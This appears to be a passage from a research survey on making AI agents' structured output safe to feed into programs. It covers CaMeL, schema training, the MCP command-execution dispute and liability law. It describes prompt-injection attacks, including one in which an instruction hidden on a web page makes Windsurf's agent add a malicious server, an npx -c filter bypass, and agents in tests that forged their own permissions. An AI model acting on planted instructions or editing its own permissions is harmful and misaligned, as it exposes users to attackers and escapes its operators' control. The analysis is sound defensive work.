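Open-ended tasks are difficult for other defences as well. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, reports a sharp drop in usefulness for every defence it tested with GPT-4o. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their comparison on this benchmark because CaMeL fixes its program in advance. Kairos cut the rate of successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Kairos as without it, but under attack it completed 37.1% of tasks with Kairos and 55.5%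 without. The loss was larger when the agent had to continue after several of its actions were held.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. The first queried a database of job applicants, the second summarised the result and the third sent messages. A malicious instruction in the database reached the second agent as untrusted data, but the second agent included it in its request to the third. The third treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. A shop would face the same danger if one agent read emails and another issued refunds.

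The proposed protocol gives each request two parts, a trusted instruction and a set of values that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. The interpreter doesn't allow anything from a tool into the instruction. On a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the proposed protocol, averaged over five models.

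These tests included newer models, and the strongest lost less usefulness. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The new protocol lowered it by less than one further point for those two. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on individual values, so the figures exclude the effect of those policies, which greatly reduced usefulness in the other studies. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without any defence. The attacks in AgentDojo date from 2024 and may be too weak to show what origin tracking adds to such a model.

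### Leaks in the tracking

Origin tracking is itself software, and its rules can have gaps. Garby and colleagues found one in how CaMeL's interpreter handles conditions. Suppose a customer's account balance is secret and a program contains these lines:

```
low  = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email("outsider@example.com", "hello")
```

If the balance is above 10,000, the third line changes `low` and the interpreter marks it as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays true and unmarked, and the program sends the email. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The outsider therefore learns whether the balance is above 10,000, although the interpreter never detected a secret value reaching the email tool. An attacker can't write this program directly, because the privileged model doesn't read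 their text, but the model may happen to produce code with the same structure.

A second gap is outside the interpreter, in an ordinary loop that reruns the program after a failure. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so each run may reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret, and enough runs reveal all of it.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and proved in Lean that programs in it can't leak in the first way. The language's interpreter is the program that calls the model, so the proof covers the software that actually runs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its policies, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The theorem still depends on the labels being correct. If the shop marks customers' emails as trusted, the interpreter will allow the text of those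 emails to determine refunds.

### When the user is the attacker

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. That suits an assistant used by staff, but in the shop's public chat the user is a customer. If someone types "refund order 2077", the privileged model receives it as a trusted instruction and will write a program that carries out the refund. The shop still has to check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

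In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026) sent 2,000 synthetic requests, 1,093 of them hostile, through a series of checks outside the model. A full set of policy rules and risk scores stopped 6.2 percentage points more attacks than ordinary permissions based on the user's role. Most of that gain came from one rule, which required the data to belong to the same customer organisation as the person asking. Once the baseline included this rule, the other rules and the risk scores added only 2.3 points, and the system wrongly refused about 4% of legitimate requests.

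Ali and colleagues designed each type of attack so that one of their checks could detect it, so the percentages don't predict results on real traffic. In a second test, they replayed AgentDojo's tool calls and checked them against two fixed rules. A destination, such as a bank account or an email address, had to appear in the user's request or in the organisation's directory, and high-risk actions such as deletions needed a matching word in the request. The rules blocked 88.9% of the attackers' goals that involved changing something or sending a message, and left 91 of the 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. The test didn't use a live model, so it can't show whether an agent would have found another way to act after a refusal.

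## Whether models should be trained to anticipate how their output is used

The rules that Ali and colleagues tested stop a bad payment whichever model requests it. A provider can also train a model to request fewer bad payments, and the attacks on the mock ticket site showed that models differ in how many they request. The benefit training can add depends on its aim, and four aims are easy to confuse.

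| Aim | In the refund example | How a training run can score it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a format | Writing 40.00 and not "forty" | With a schema validator |
| Writing safe queries and code | Using a placeholder for the order number | With tests, code scanners and trial attacks |
| Judging what the receiving program will do | Recognising that the call pays out real money | Only by imitating the receiving program |
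| Signalling doubt or refusal in a form a program can detect | Returning "unsure" for a vague complaint | By comparing the signal with whether the answer was right |

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or person scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Correct format is the easiest aim to train for, because a validator can score any number of attempts. Anticipating how the receiving program will use the output is the hardest, because the provider usually trains the model before the shop has written the code that will receive its refunds. Tools that the provider defines are an exception. Anthropic trains Claude on the schema it publishes for running shell commands, so Claude can learn what happens to a command after writing it.

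### OpenAI's rules for programmatic use

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the company's public description of how its models should behave, included a developer setting called `interactive`. It was true by default, and developers whose software would parse the output could set it to false. The model would then return exactly the requested output, without small talk, clarifying questions or the backticks that usually surround code, even if the request was somewhat ambiguous. OpenAI had not yet used the draft in that form, but intended it as a guide for the researchers and labellers who create training data.

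Such a setting is a dependable signal because the application controls it, and neither the model nor a customer can change it. OpenAI had dropped it by October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should assume a person is reading unless the developer attaches a JSON schema to the request or writes something like "just the code, with no formatting". In one example, a developer asks for an HTML form with no markdown formatting, and the correct output is the bare form. Without that instruction, the correct output is a friendly opening line followed by a code block. A developer who inserts the output straight into a file therefore depends on the model detecting a short phrase.

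OpenAI ranks its rules by authority. The section on programmatic use is a *guideline*, the lowest rank, which context alone can override. The rules on side effects have the highest rank, and developers can't override them. They require the model to minimize side effects such as spending money, especially if the effects are irreversible. If the user's goals are unclear, the model should err on the side of caution.

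These two sets of rules can conflict. Suppose the shop runs a nightly job that turns emailed complaints into refund objects. A customer writes that "the mug" is broken, but the order contains two mugs at different prices. Under the guideline, the model would pick one and proceed, while the higher-ranking rules favour holding the refund. The model should therefore hold it, but nobody is there to answer a question, and the refund schema may have no field for one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer who accepts only function calls gets round this by giving the model a function named `ask_clarifying_question`, which puts the question in a form the software can recognise and pass on.

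OpenAI also restricts what the model should change. In another example, a developer asks the model to add type annotations to a short function and return only the modified code. The function should find the smallest number in a list, but it starts from 0, so it returns 0 for a list of positive numbers. The correct output adds the types and leaves the bug. If a user makes the same request in a chat, the model should still leave the bug but point it out.

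An example with data shows the reason for this rule. Suppose the shop uses a model to copy suppliers' invoices into JSON, and one invoice lists items at 40 and 15 dollars but a total of 65. A faithful copy fails the check that the total equals the sum, so someone at the shop calls the supplier. If the model instead changes the total to 55, the check passes, and the shop never learns whether the invoice was wrong or the model missed a third item. But a faithful copy can also omit a problem the model detected, as happens with the bug in the function. The developer can fix that by adding a warnings field to the schema, as long as some program or person reads it.

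OpenAI has since updated the text at least twice, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The 18 December 2025 version added principles for users under 18. The 18 August 2026 version clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Neither summary in the notes mentions programmatic use, so the rules on it have probably not changed much, though both updates also included small edits that the summaries don't list.

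A rule in the Model Spec also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models don't yet fully follow the spec. Training can lag behind the spec or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and no training run covers every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

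### Refusing when the format has no room for it

OpenAI wants its models to keep to a requested format even if the best answer doesn't fit, but to break it if they need to refuse and the format offers no way to do so. In OpenAI's example, a user demands a YES or NO answer to whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5. Either word could disclose private information, so the model should reply with a sentence explaining that it can't answer.

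Constrained decoding can prevent a model from refusing. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.97 to `Sorry`, 0.02 to `NO` and 0.01 to `YES`. A grammar that permits only `YES` and `NO` removes `Sorry`, and the engine rescales the remaining probabilities, so the output is `NO` two times in three and `YES` one time in three. The receiving program gets a valid answer, with no sign that the model would almost certainly have refused.

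OpenAI makes refusal possible again by returning it in a separate `refusal` field of the API response, outside the developer's schema. The shop's code can check for this field and hand the case to staff. If the code reads only the refund object, it may crash or, worse, continue with missing values.

The separate field is only for refusals on safety grounds, so the developer has to give the model a way to respond within the schema when a complaint is too vague to act on. The refund schema could include a `decision` field that accepts `refund`, `decline` or `ask_staff`, and let the amount be null for the last two. This field should come first so that the model decides whether to pay before it chooses an amount. A shop that runs an open-weight model also needs a safety refusal option in the schema, unless its engine offers a separate channel for those refusals.

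Giving a model the option to decline does not ensure that the model will use it. In Lee's tests, small models often became worse at declining when a grammar constrained their output, even though the grammar always allowed "None".

### Guidance from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic relies more on general principles. Under its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should treat instructions inside documents, emails and tool results as information, not commands. It should also be open about declining all or part of a task, and should not present a deliberately weaker result as the best available. For the shop, this would rule out entering a one-dollar refund to satisfy the schema when Claude has decided against paying. But Claude needs somewhere to write its objection, so this principle depends on the developer's schema as much as OpenAI's rule does.

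Google's guide to structured output in the Gemini API instead advises developers to check the output in application code before using it, because valid JSON may contain wrong values.

### Training against a schema validator

In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that GPT-4o with Structured Outputs scored 100% on the company's own test of complex schemas, while a GPT-4 model from 2023 scored under 40%. Newtuple's *OpenAI Structured Outputs* reports that training alone had brought GPT-4o to 93%, and that OpenAI added constrained decoding because this was not reliable enough. At 93% per call, an agent that makes 50 calls in a row would complete them all without a format error less than 3% of the time. Both models are now obsolete, and simple schemas like the refund would have produced fewer errors.

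In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a validator to score model outputs. They collected about 40,000 schemas from real software and set three kinds of task. In the first, the model has to fill in a complicated schema. In the second, it also has to follow rules that appear only in a field's description, such as the requirements for a strong password. In the third, it has to insert a string full of quotation marks and backslashes without breaking the JSON.

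Pass-or-fail scores taught the model little, because on hard schemas nearly every attempt fails and the scores don't show which failure came closest. Lu and colleagues therefore awarded partial credit for the share of tokens that were correct. The model writes several answers to each task, and training compares the score of each with the average of the others:

advantage of answer i = score of answer i − average score of the other answers

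Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average of the other three, so the first has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the last has about −0.43. Training makes answers like the first more likely and answers like the last less likely. Before each field, the model also had to write comments about the structure, which the validator ignored. In short trial runs on a smaller model, adding these comments helped more than partial credit did.

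The table gives the share of correct outputs from Llama 3.1 8B before training, after fine-tuning on examples of correct output, and after reinforcement learning.

| Task | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated schema | 64.3% | 74.6% | 90.5% |
| Rules in descriptions | 33.1% | 46.6% | 78.7% |
| Awkward strings | 12.0% | 60.6% | 69.9% |
| All three | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% |

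The last two tasks are relevant to the shop. If a library moves the 50-dollar maximum out of the enforced schema and into a field description, only the model's training makes it likely to stay within the limit. A model that correctly escapes the quotation marks in a customer's complaint won't produce the broken JSON that a poorly written repair program might misread. But after training, about one in five outputs was still wrong in the first of these tasks and three in ten in the second.

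Training on format also affected whether the models called tools. On a public benchmark of function calls, the 8-billion-parameter model correctly made no call in 60% of the cases where none of the tools suited the request. This fell to 25% after fine-tuning but was 66% after reinforcement learning. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it fell from 73% to 47% after fine-tuning and 45% after reinforcement learning. The scores before training are inflated, because the models could barely write a valid call in JSON and so made few unwanted ones. Still, a developer who trains a small model to write good refund calls should test whether it has also become more likely to issue refunds.

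Lu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning largely preserved the models' reasoning, but their figures are hard to trust. In their results, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.6% on MATH500 when answering in JSON before this training, more than twice what Reddy and colleagues measured for the same model with no required format.

### Rewarding the content as well as the format

A validator can't distinguish 40.00 from 400.00, so a model trained only against a validator gets the same reward for either. Other researchers also compare the output with a known answer. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) describes two rewards, one for using the required tags correctly and one for matching the fields and length of a reference object.

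*SO-Bench* (2025), which tests models that extract data from images, combines field accuracy and schema validity in a single score. It starts from the share of fields that are right and reduces it by a fifth if the object breaks the schema. An object with every field right but a schema error would score 0.8, slightly more than the 0.75 for a valid object with three of four fields right. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with this score as the reward raised schema validity significantly but field accuracy only a little. The researchers suspect that so small a model can't learn much more from its own attempts and would do better with examples from a stronger one.

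The evidence is mixed on whether models can apply what they learn to new formats. *RL-Struct* (2025) separately rewards valid syntax, complete structure and correct content, and reports 91.2% accuracy on function calls with schemas outside the training data. *FMBench* (2026) treats finding rewards that work across very different formats as an open problem. GPT-5.4 nano's trouble with enforced XML also suggests that transfer is unreliable.

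Tests with simple schemas can make the problem look solved. According to *DACA-GRPO* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model reached nearly 100% on an older JSON benchmark after reinforcement learning. On nested schemas from GitHub, the strongest existing training method in the comparison reached 72.57%. The paper's method raised the scores of the methods it was combined with by up to 14 points.

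Training of this kind works well alongside constrained decoding. The more likely a model is to produce valid output on its own, the less a constraint has to change the model's original distribution. If the success rates of Lu and colleagues' model stand in for that probability, training lowers the minimum divergence from the original distribution from about 1.01 to 0.23.

### Training for safe queries and code

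Secure code matters most when a model writes the shop's refund function, because any flaw in it then affects every later customer. A well-trained model would write the lookup like this:

`SELECT charge_id FROM orders WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?`

The placeholders prevent SQL injection, and the second condition stops the refund of order 2077 as long as the surrounding code takes the customer's number from the login session. Here good model behavior produces a deterministic check that keeps working even if the shop later changes models.

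He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, trained a small add-on that steers a code model towards secure programs without changing the model's own weights. They used pairs of programs from before and after a security fix, and focused the training on the lines that differed. The share of secure programs from a 2.7-billion-parameter model rose from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the model produced working code almost as often as before. When they reversed the training, the share fell to 36.8%, so whoever controls the training can also use it to make the model's code less secure.

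Short programs with one known weakness are easier for models to get right than whole applications. *BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025) tested models by having them write complete web back ends and then attacking the code. The best model at the time produced working code in 62% of cases, and on average the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. Newer models perform better, and the figures don't separate the effect of security training from general skill.

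The score has to reward security and function together, since most of the patches that Ma and colleagues tested achieved only one. A scanner alone is a weak scorer because it looks for known patterns and can't determine whose orders a query should return. A trial attack can test whether a query returns the wrong person's orders, but only if someone has written down who may see which orders.

Safe habits provide much weaker protection when the model writes the query at run time, because the customer's message is then part of the model's input. An attacker can try to word the message so that the model drops the second condition. The row-level permissions in the database still apply, whatever query the model writes.

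### Doubt as a value that a program can read

By default, OpenAI wants models to express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages, unless the developer or user asks for them. That suits a reader, but a program that needs an amount can't act on "I think". The shop would need a `confidence` field, and its code could then send any refund with a confidence below, say, 0.9 to staff.

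The number is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. One way to train for this is to deduct (c − y)² from the reward, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The expected penalty is smallest when the model's reported confidence, c, equals its true chance of being right, p. A model that is right 80% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.16 if it reports 0.8, and 0.20 if it reports 1.

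*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes the difficulties of having models state their confidence in JSON. One small model, Gemma 4 E2B, needed a large extra reward for correct formatting to reduce the risk that training would collapse. With another, Qwen3 4B, the engine enforced the format, but some outputs were still invalid because they reached the token limit. The researchers repaired broken JSON before scoring it and ignored extra text around the object. They counted any answer that remained unreadable as a wrong answer given with full confidence, the worst possible result.

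That gives the model a strong reason to write readable JSON. But the repairs weaken this incentive, because a model that isn't penalized for adding text around its JSON may keep doing so, and a shop with a strict parser would then reject the output. A team that knows which program will receive the model's output should use that program's parser to score the output during training.

Confidence scores that are well calibrated on average also don't protect against an attacker. The model generates the score just as it generates the refund amount, so a message that gets it to output a refund for order 2077 may also get it to output a confidence of 0.98. The shop can safely use a low score to stop a refund, but it shouldn't let a high score replace the check on who placed the order.

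### Whether good behaviour carries over

No provider can train a model on every receiving program, so the broader aims require behaviour that carries over to unfamiliar ones. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that some alignment training carries over. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

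By analogy, training a model on thousands of refund schemas might teach it to do well on refund schemas, while explaining why a program can't detect an obvious mistake might help it produce output for programs it has never encountered. This is a guess, because the experiments tested ethical conduct, not structured output. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

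Training on code can also have unwanted effects on a model's other behavior. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. A provider that wants a model to produce vulnerable code, for instance to test a scanner, therefore has to pay attention to the reasons for writing it that are included in the training data.

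### The case for training

A parser receives only a refund object, but the model also has the conversation that led to it. If a customer who bought a mug asks only about its guarantee and the model outputs a refund, the model is the only component in the chain that can detect that nobody asked for one.

In some products, the developer has no record to check the model's output against. OpenAI gives the example of a spam filter that must answer YES or NO. The comment under review advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note telling language models that it is definitely not spam. A format check would accept either answer, so unless a person or a second model reviews the comment, the developer has to rely on the model to ignore the note.

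Training, like a check in a shared framework, reaches products whose developers forgot to write their own checks. But a developer may see few failures in testing and conclude that no check is necessary.

### The case against relying on it

A model can see the conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that it "rarely knows" how its output will be used downstream or what safeguards surround it. A wrong guess can do damage. Suppose a shop's customer has the surname O'Brien, and the model doubles the apostrophe to prevent SQL injection. If the shop uses a parameterised query, the database stores the name as O''Brien, and a later search for O'Brien finds nothing. If the name goes to a web page instead, the doubled apostrophe gives no protection. PHP's `magic_quotes` failed for the same reason, because it escaped input regardless of where it would be used. The model should write the plain name and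 leave the encoding to the program that inserts it into the query or page.

Developers can supply some of the missing information. OpenAI recommends that they describe each tool well enough for the model to judge its side effects, since the model should behave differently in a disposable sandbox than on someone's own computer. That advice is sensible, but the model receives the description as text, which an attacker can also write. A planted email could claim that the payment service is in test mode and that no money will move. OpenAI says the model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise. A model that follows this rule will disregard the email, which has no authority to instruct it, but the tests on the ticket site showed that models differ greatly in how well they resist such claims.

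A developer can't inspect a model's trained behavior or hold it fixed the way they can a line of code. The behavior may weaken when the provider updates the model, or disappear when the developer switches to a cheaper one, without any change in the developer's own code. Testing helps only against the attacks and mistakes the testers thought of.

A helpful model may also change data without anyone noticing, as with the corrected invoice. As the model's guesses improve, staff will check for wrong ones less often, so it is safer to train a model to report a suspected problem than to fix it. The refund object can carry the customer's figure unchanged, with a warning that it doesn't match the order, and the shop's code can hold the payment until someone has reviewed it.

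OpenAI's rules for agents divide the work in a similar way. Before a long task, the model and the user should agree on its scope, which OpenAI suggests recording in a semi-structured form with fields such as `allowed_tools`, `latest_time` and `max_cost`. The model can use its understanding of the request to propose a budget, such as 40 dollars for one broken mug, and the platform can then refuse any payment above that. The platform has to keep the agreed record where the model can't edit it, because agents in Baig and colleagues' tests forged their own permissions when they found they could write to the file.

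## Whom contracts, standards and laws hold responsible

If the shop refunds 400 dollars instead of 40, contracts and courts determine who bears the 360-dollar loss, while security guidance mostly covers who should check the model's output. For a refund, nearly all of these sources hold the shop responsible, but some government guidance and EU law put duties on the companies that supply the shop.

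### Security guidance

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, under which Shifat and colleagues classified twelve advisories, makes the application's developers responsible for validation. OWASP reasons that anyone who can write to the model can influence its output, so connecting that output to a function gives them indirect access to that function. It therefore advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate whatever it sends to their backend. It also advises them to encode the output for its destination, use parameterised queries and log the output to detect unusual patterns.

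If the model is treated as a user, order 2077 shouldn't be refunded, because a customer who typed that number into a web form shouldn't get the refund either. The rule helps less with the amount of 400.00, because OWASP treats overreliance on a model's accuracy as a separate problem. A developer could follow the advice on output handling and still pay that amount if it is a number within the permitted range.

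OWASP can't enforce its list, but a business customer can write it into a contract, and a lawyer can cite it as evidence of what careful developers do.

Government agencies ask more of suppliers. In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and partner agencies in other countries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The agencies want providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of users further down the chain, who often can't see or judge the risks. Providers should make the safest setting the default and warn users about any risk they can't remove. By this standard, an engine that can't enforce the shop's 50-dollar maximum should reject the schema or at least issue a warning.

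Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), the companies that build a system and those that operate it should both ensure that its permissions on other systems go no further than its function requires. The code and the guidelines are voluntary.

### Providers' promises and their terms

OpenAI promises developers who use Structured Outputs that they needn't validate or retry badly formatted responses. The same guide warns that the output can still contain mistakes, and suggests clearer instructions, examples or simpler subtasks. These make a wrong amount less likely but don't catch one when it occurs. Google's guide is more useful here because it tells developers to check values in application code.

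OpenAI also describes handling a tool call's arguments as they arrive, before the model has finished. That suits a page that displays fields one at a time, but it would be dangerous for the refund. The text 400.00 may first arrive as 40, and code that acted on the partial value would pay 40 instead of 400.

The providers' contracts give customers the job of checking content. OpenAI's 2025 business terms made customers responsible for evaluating whether output was accurate and suited to their use. Anthropic's commercial terms gave customers the same responsibility, with human review where appropriate, and required them to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. In its Gemini API terms, Google told developers to use discretion before relying on generated content.

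Human review is awkward for a feature meant to let programs act on output that nobody reads. The shop can do much of the evaluation in code, but the terms don't specify which checks are enough.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms also capped most of what a customer could recover at the fees it had paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose the shop pays its provider 2,000 dollars a year, and a fault in the engine lets through 40 refunds of 400 dollars each that should have been 40 dollars each. The shop loses 14,400 dollars. Even if the provider was the cheapest cost avoider and the shop proved it was at fault, a cap of this kind would leave the shop with at least 12,400 dollars of the loss.

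Both companies did accept one kind of liability for output. They agreed, with conditions, to defend business customers against claims that the output infringed someone's copyright. Providers control a model's training, which largely determines whether it reproduces protected text. They have less reason to offer the same protection for refund decisions, because the shop's records determine whether a refund is right.

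Banks may take a similar position to the model providers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear the losses an AI agent causes. A bank that receives a valid instruction from an authorised account is much like the shop's payment service, which can't check whether the customer's mug was broken.

### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools, in November 2024 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. A 2026 dispute over MCP's design raised the question whether a shared component should enforce a safe default or leave that to each developer.

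An application can run an MCP server, a program that offers tools, on its own machine. The developer supplies a command, and MCP's software kit starts that program and exchanges messages with it through its standard input and output, a method called STDIO. The shop's configuration for looking up orders might be:

`{"command":"python","args":["orders_server.py"]}`

The kit runs whatever command it receives. If the program turns out not to be an MCP server, the kit returns an error only after the program has run, so a command that deletes every file would already have deleted them.

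OX Security, which sells security software, reported this behaviour in January 2026. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, OX says that it repeatedly recommended changes to the protocol and that Anthropic declined them, calling the behaviour "expected". Anthropic changed its guidance but not the design. OX also says that Anthropic made developers responsible for sanitisation, the removal of dangerous content from input. That is OX's paraphrase, since "expected" is the only word it quotes from Anthropic's response. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability*, LangChain similarly holds that application authors must validate and sanitise their inputs.

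OX reports 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The downloads measure how widely people use the software. An attacker can exploit an installation only if outside text can reach the command. The shop's configuration above is safe in this respect because the developer wrote it and customers can't change it.

OX Security's tests are stronger evidence. Its researchers ran commands on six live services, including Letta AI, which hosts agents with long-term memory. Letta's web page offered two ways to connect a server, neither of which ran a local command. But Letta's own server didn't check that requests used one of those two, and it also accepted a third, STDIO, which does run a local command. The researchers altered a request after it left the page to use STDIO, and ran a command on Letta's machines. OX also found over 915 publicly reachable installations of LangFlow,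 a tool for building AI workflows, which gave a session token to anyone who asked for one. When OX published its list of flaws, only three of the ten products on it had a patch.

Defenders of the design argue that starting programs is the kit's job. TechTalks reports that Anthropic, LangChain and Microsoft called the behaviour intentional and mainly argued that a universal standard should be flexible and not restrict what developers can run. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* gives the more technical argument that sanitising the command would either break the connection or move the harmful content one layer down.

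One of OX's own tests supports the technical argument. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got past both checks with `npx`, a permitted command that can run any other command through its `-c` option. OX took this as proof that each application's own filter is a poor defence, but a similar filter inside MCP's kit would have had the same weakness.

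flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four other changes that OX has proposed. The table compares them with the Flowise attack and with an attack on Windsurf, a code editor whose AI agent could write its own MCP configuration.

| Proposed change | Would it stop the Flowise attack? | Would it stop the Windsurf attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Start only servers from a fixed list, with fixed arguments | Yes | Only if the agent can't edit the list |
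| Block high-risk commands by default | Only if the rules cover `npx -c` | Only if the rules cover the attacker's command |
| Require a "dangerous mode" flag for commands that can vary | No, if the developer sets the flag | No, if the editor sets the flag |
| Require marketplaces to verify who publishes a server | No | No |

The last change addresses malicious downloads. OX submitted a harmless test server to 11 marketplaces, and nine published it without a security review.

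The flag would do little to stop these two attacks, but developers would have to accept the risk knowingly, and reviewers could more easily find the code that takes it. That is close to what the government guidelines mean by a safe default. But existing applications that build commands from variables would stop working until somebody added the flag.

According to Cantina, MCP's guidance describes setting up local servers as a risk of arbitrary code execution and calls for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing. MCP's *Security Policy* warns that the STDIO connection "is not a sandbox" and makes anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges responsible for isolating them. The project and OX therefore agree that applications need protection, but OX wants the kit to enforce some of that protection.

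### Configuration that a model writes

In many of OX's cases a person typed the hostile command, but in Windsurf the model wrote it. The editor kept its MCP configuration in a file called `mcp.json`, which its AI agent had permission to change.

In the attack OX describes, a developer visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. When Windsurf itself requests the page, the site sends different content, which contains a hidden instruction. The agent follows it and adds a new server to `mcp.json` without first showing the developer the change. Windsurf immediately starts the server, which runs the attacker's command on the developer's computer.

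The new entry is valid JSON with a command and a list of arguments, so a schema validator would accept it. MCP's kit can't help much either, because it receives the command from the editor without any information about who wrote it. An editor also has to start whatever servers its users choose, so its makers would probably turn on any "dangerous mode" flag for everyone.

Windsurf's makers were best placed to prevent this attack. They could have stopped the agent from writing to the file, or displayed the new command and waited for approval. OX considers Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI vulnerable too, but attacks on those products needed some action from the user. According to TechTalks, makers of such editors argue that users must decide whether to trust their workspace. That argument is reasonable if the user sees the command before it runs, but weak if the screen shows only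 a harmless-looking summary.

The shop could have the same problem with an office agent that reads complaints and can edit files on its server. An instruction hidden in a complaint could make the agent add a command to the configuration, which would give the attacker control of the server. The checks on refund amounts wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker wouldn't need to request a refund. The shop should therefore keep its configuration where the agent can't edit it.

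### Product liability in the EU

EU law lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products without proving that the maker was careless. These rules date from 1985 and were updated in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The updated directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

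None of the three refund failures supports a claim under the directive. ActuIA explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even when it is not at fault, but not for lost money. The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of private data, but it gives no rights to businesses. A shop that bought its assistant from a software company and lost 360 dollars would have to rely on the sales contract.

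The result changes if a wrong number can injure someone. Suppose a company sells a home heating system in which a model sets the tap water temperature. The model writes 80 degrees instead of 40, the controller accepts it because it has no upper limit, and a resident gets scalded. The resident has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court can presume either if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the resident shows that it is likely. The lack of an upper limit would be strong evidence of a defect, since people can reasonably expect a heating system not to scald them.

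The resident can claim from the company whose brand is on the system. If a defective component caused the injury, its maker is liable too, and this rule could cover the maker of a model built into the product. Contracts between the companies, including liability caps like those in the model providers' terms, can divide the cost between them but can't reduce what the resident receives.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a product remains liable for the whole product. If a heating company shipped a version of vLLM with the flaw CVE-2025-9141 and an attacker used the flaw to overheat the water, the company couldn't avoid liability by blaming vLLM's maintainers. This gives companies a reason to inspect the free components they use.

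The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Claims for lost money therefore still depend mainly on contracts and on each country's law of negligence.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems. Authorities can fine companies that break it, but the Act itself doesn't entitle a customer to compensation for a wrong refund. The latest amendments postponed the most demanding duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amendments to 27 July 2026.

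Under the Act, a *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. If the shop builds its assistant on another company's model, the shop is the assistant's provider and deployer, and the other company is the model's provider. If the shop buys a finished assistant, it is normally just the deployer. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the Act to providers on the EU market wherever they are based, including American model companies.

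| Rules | Apply from | Effect on the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency towards users | 2 August 2026 | Customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Two new bans on sexual imagery | 2 December 2026 | None |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | None, unless the shop adds such a use |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | None |

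The law firm Cobalt points out that the amendments did not postpone the general start of the transparency duties. These duties don't require anyone to check the refund, so a customer can know that they are talking to a machine and still receive the wrong amount.

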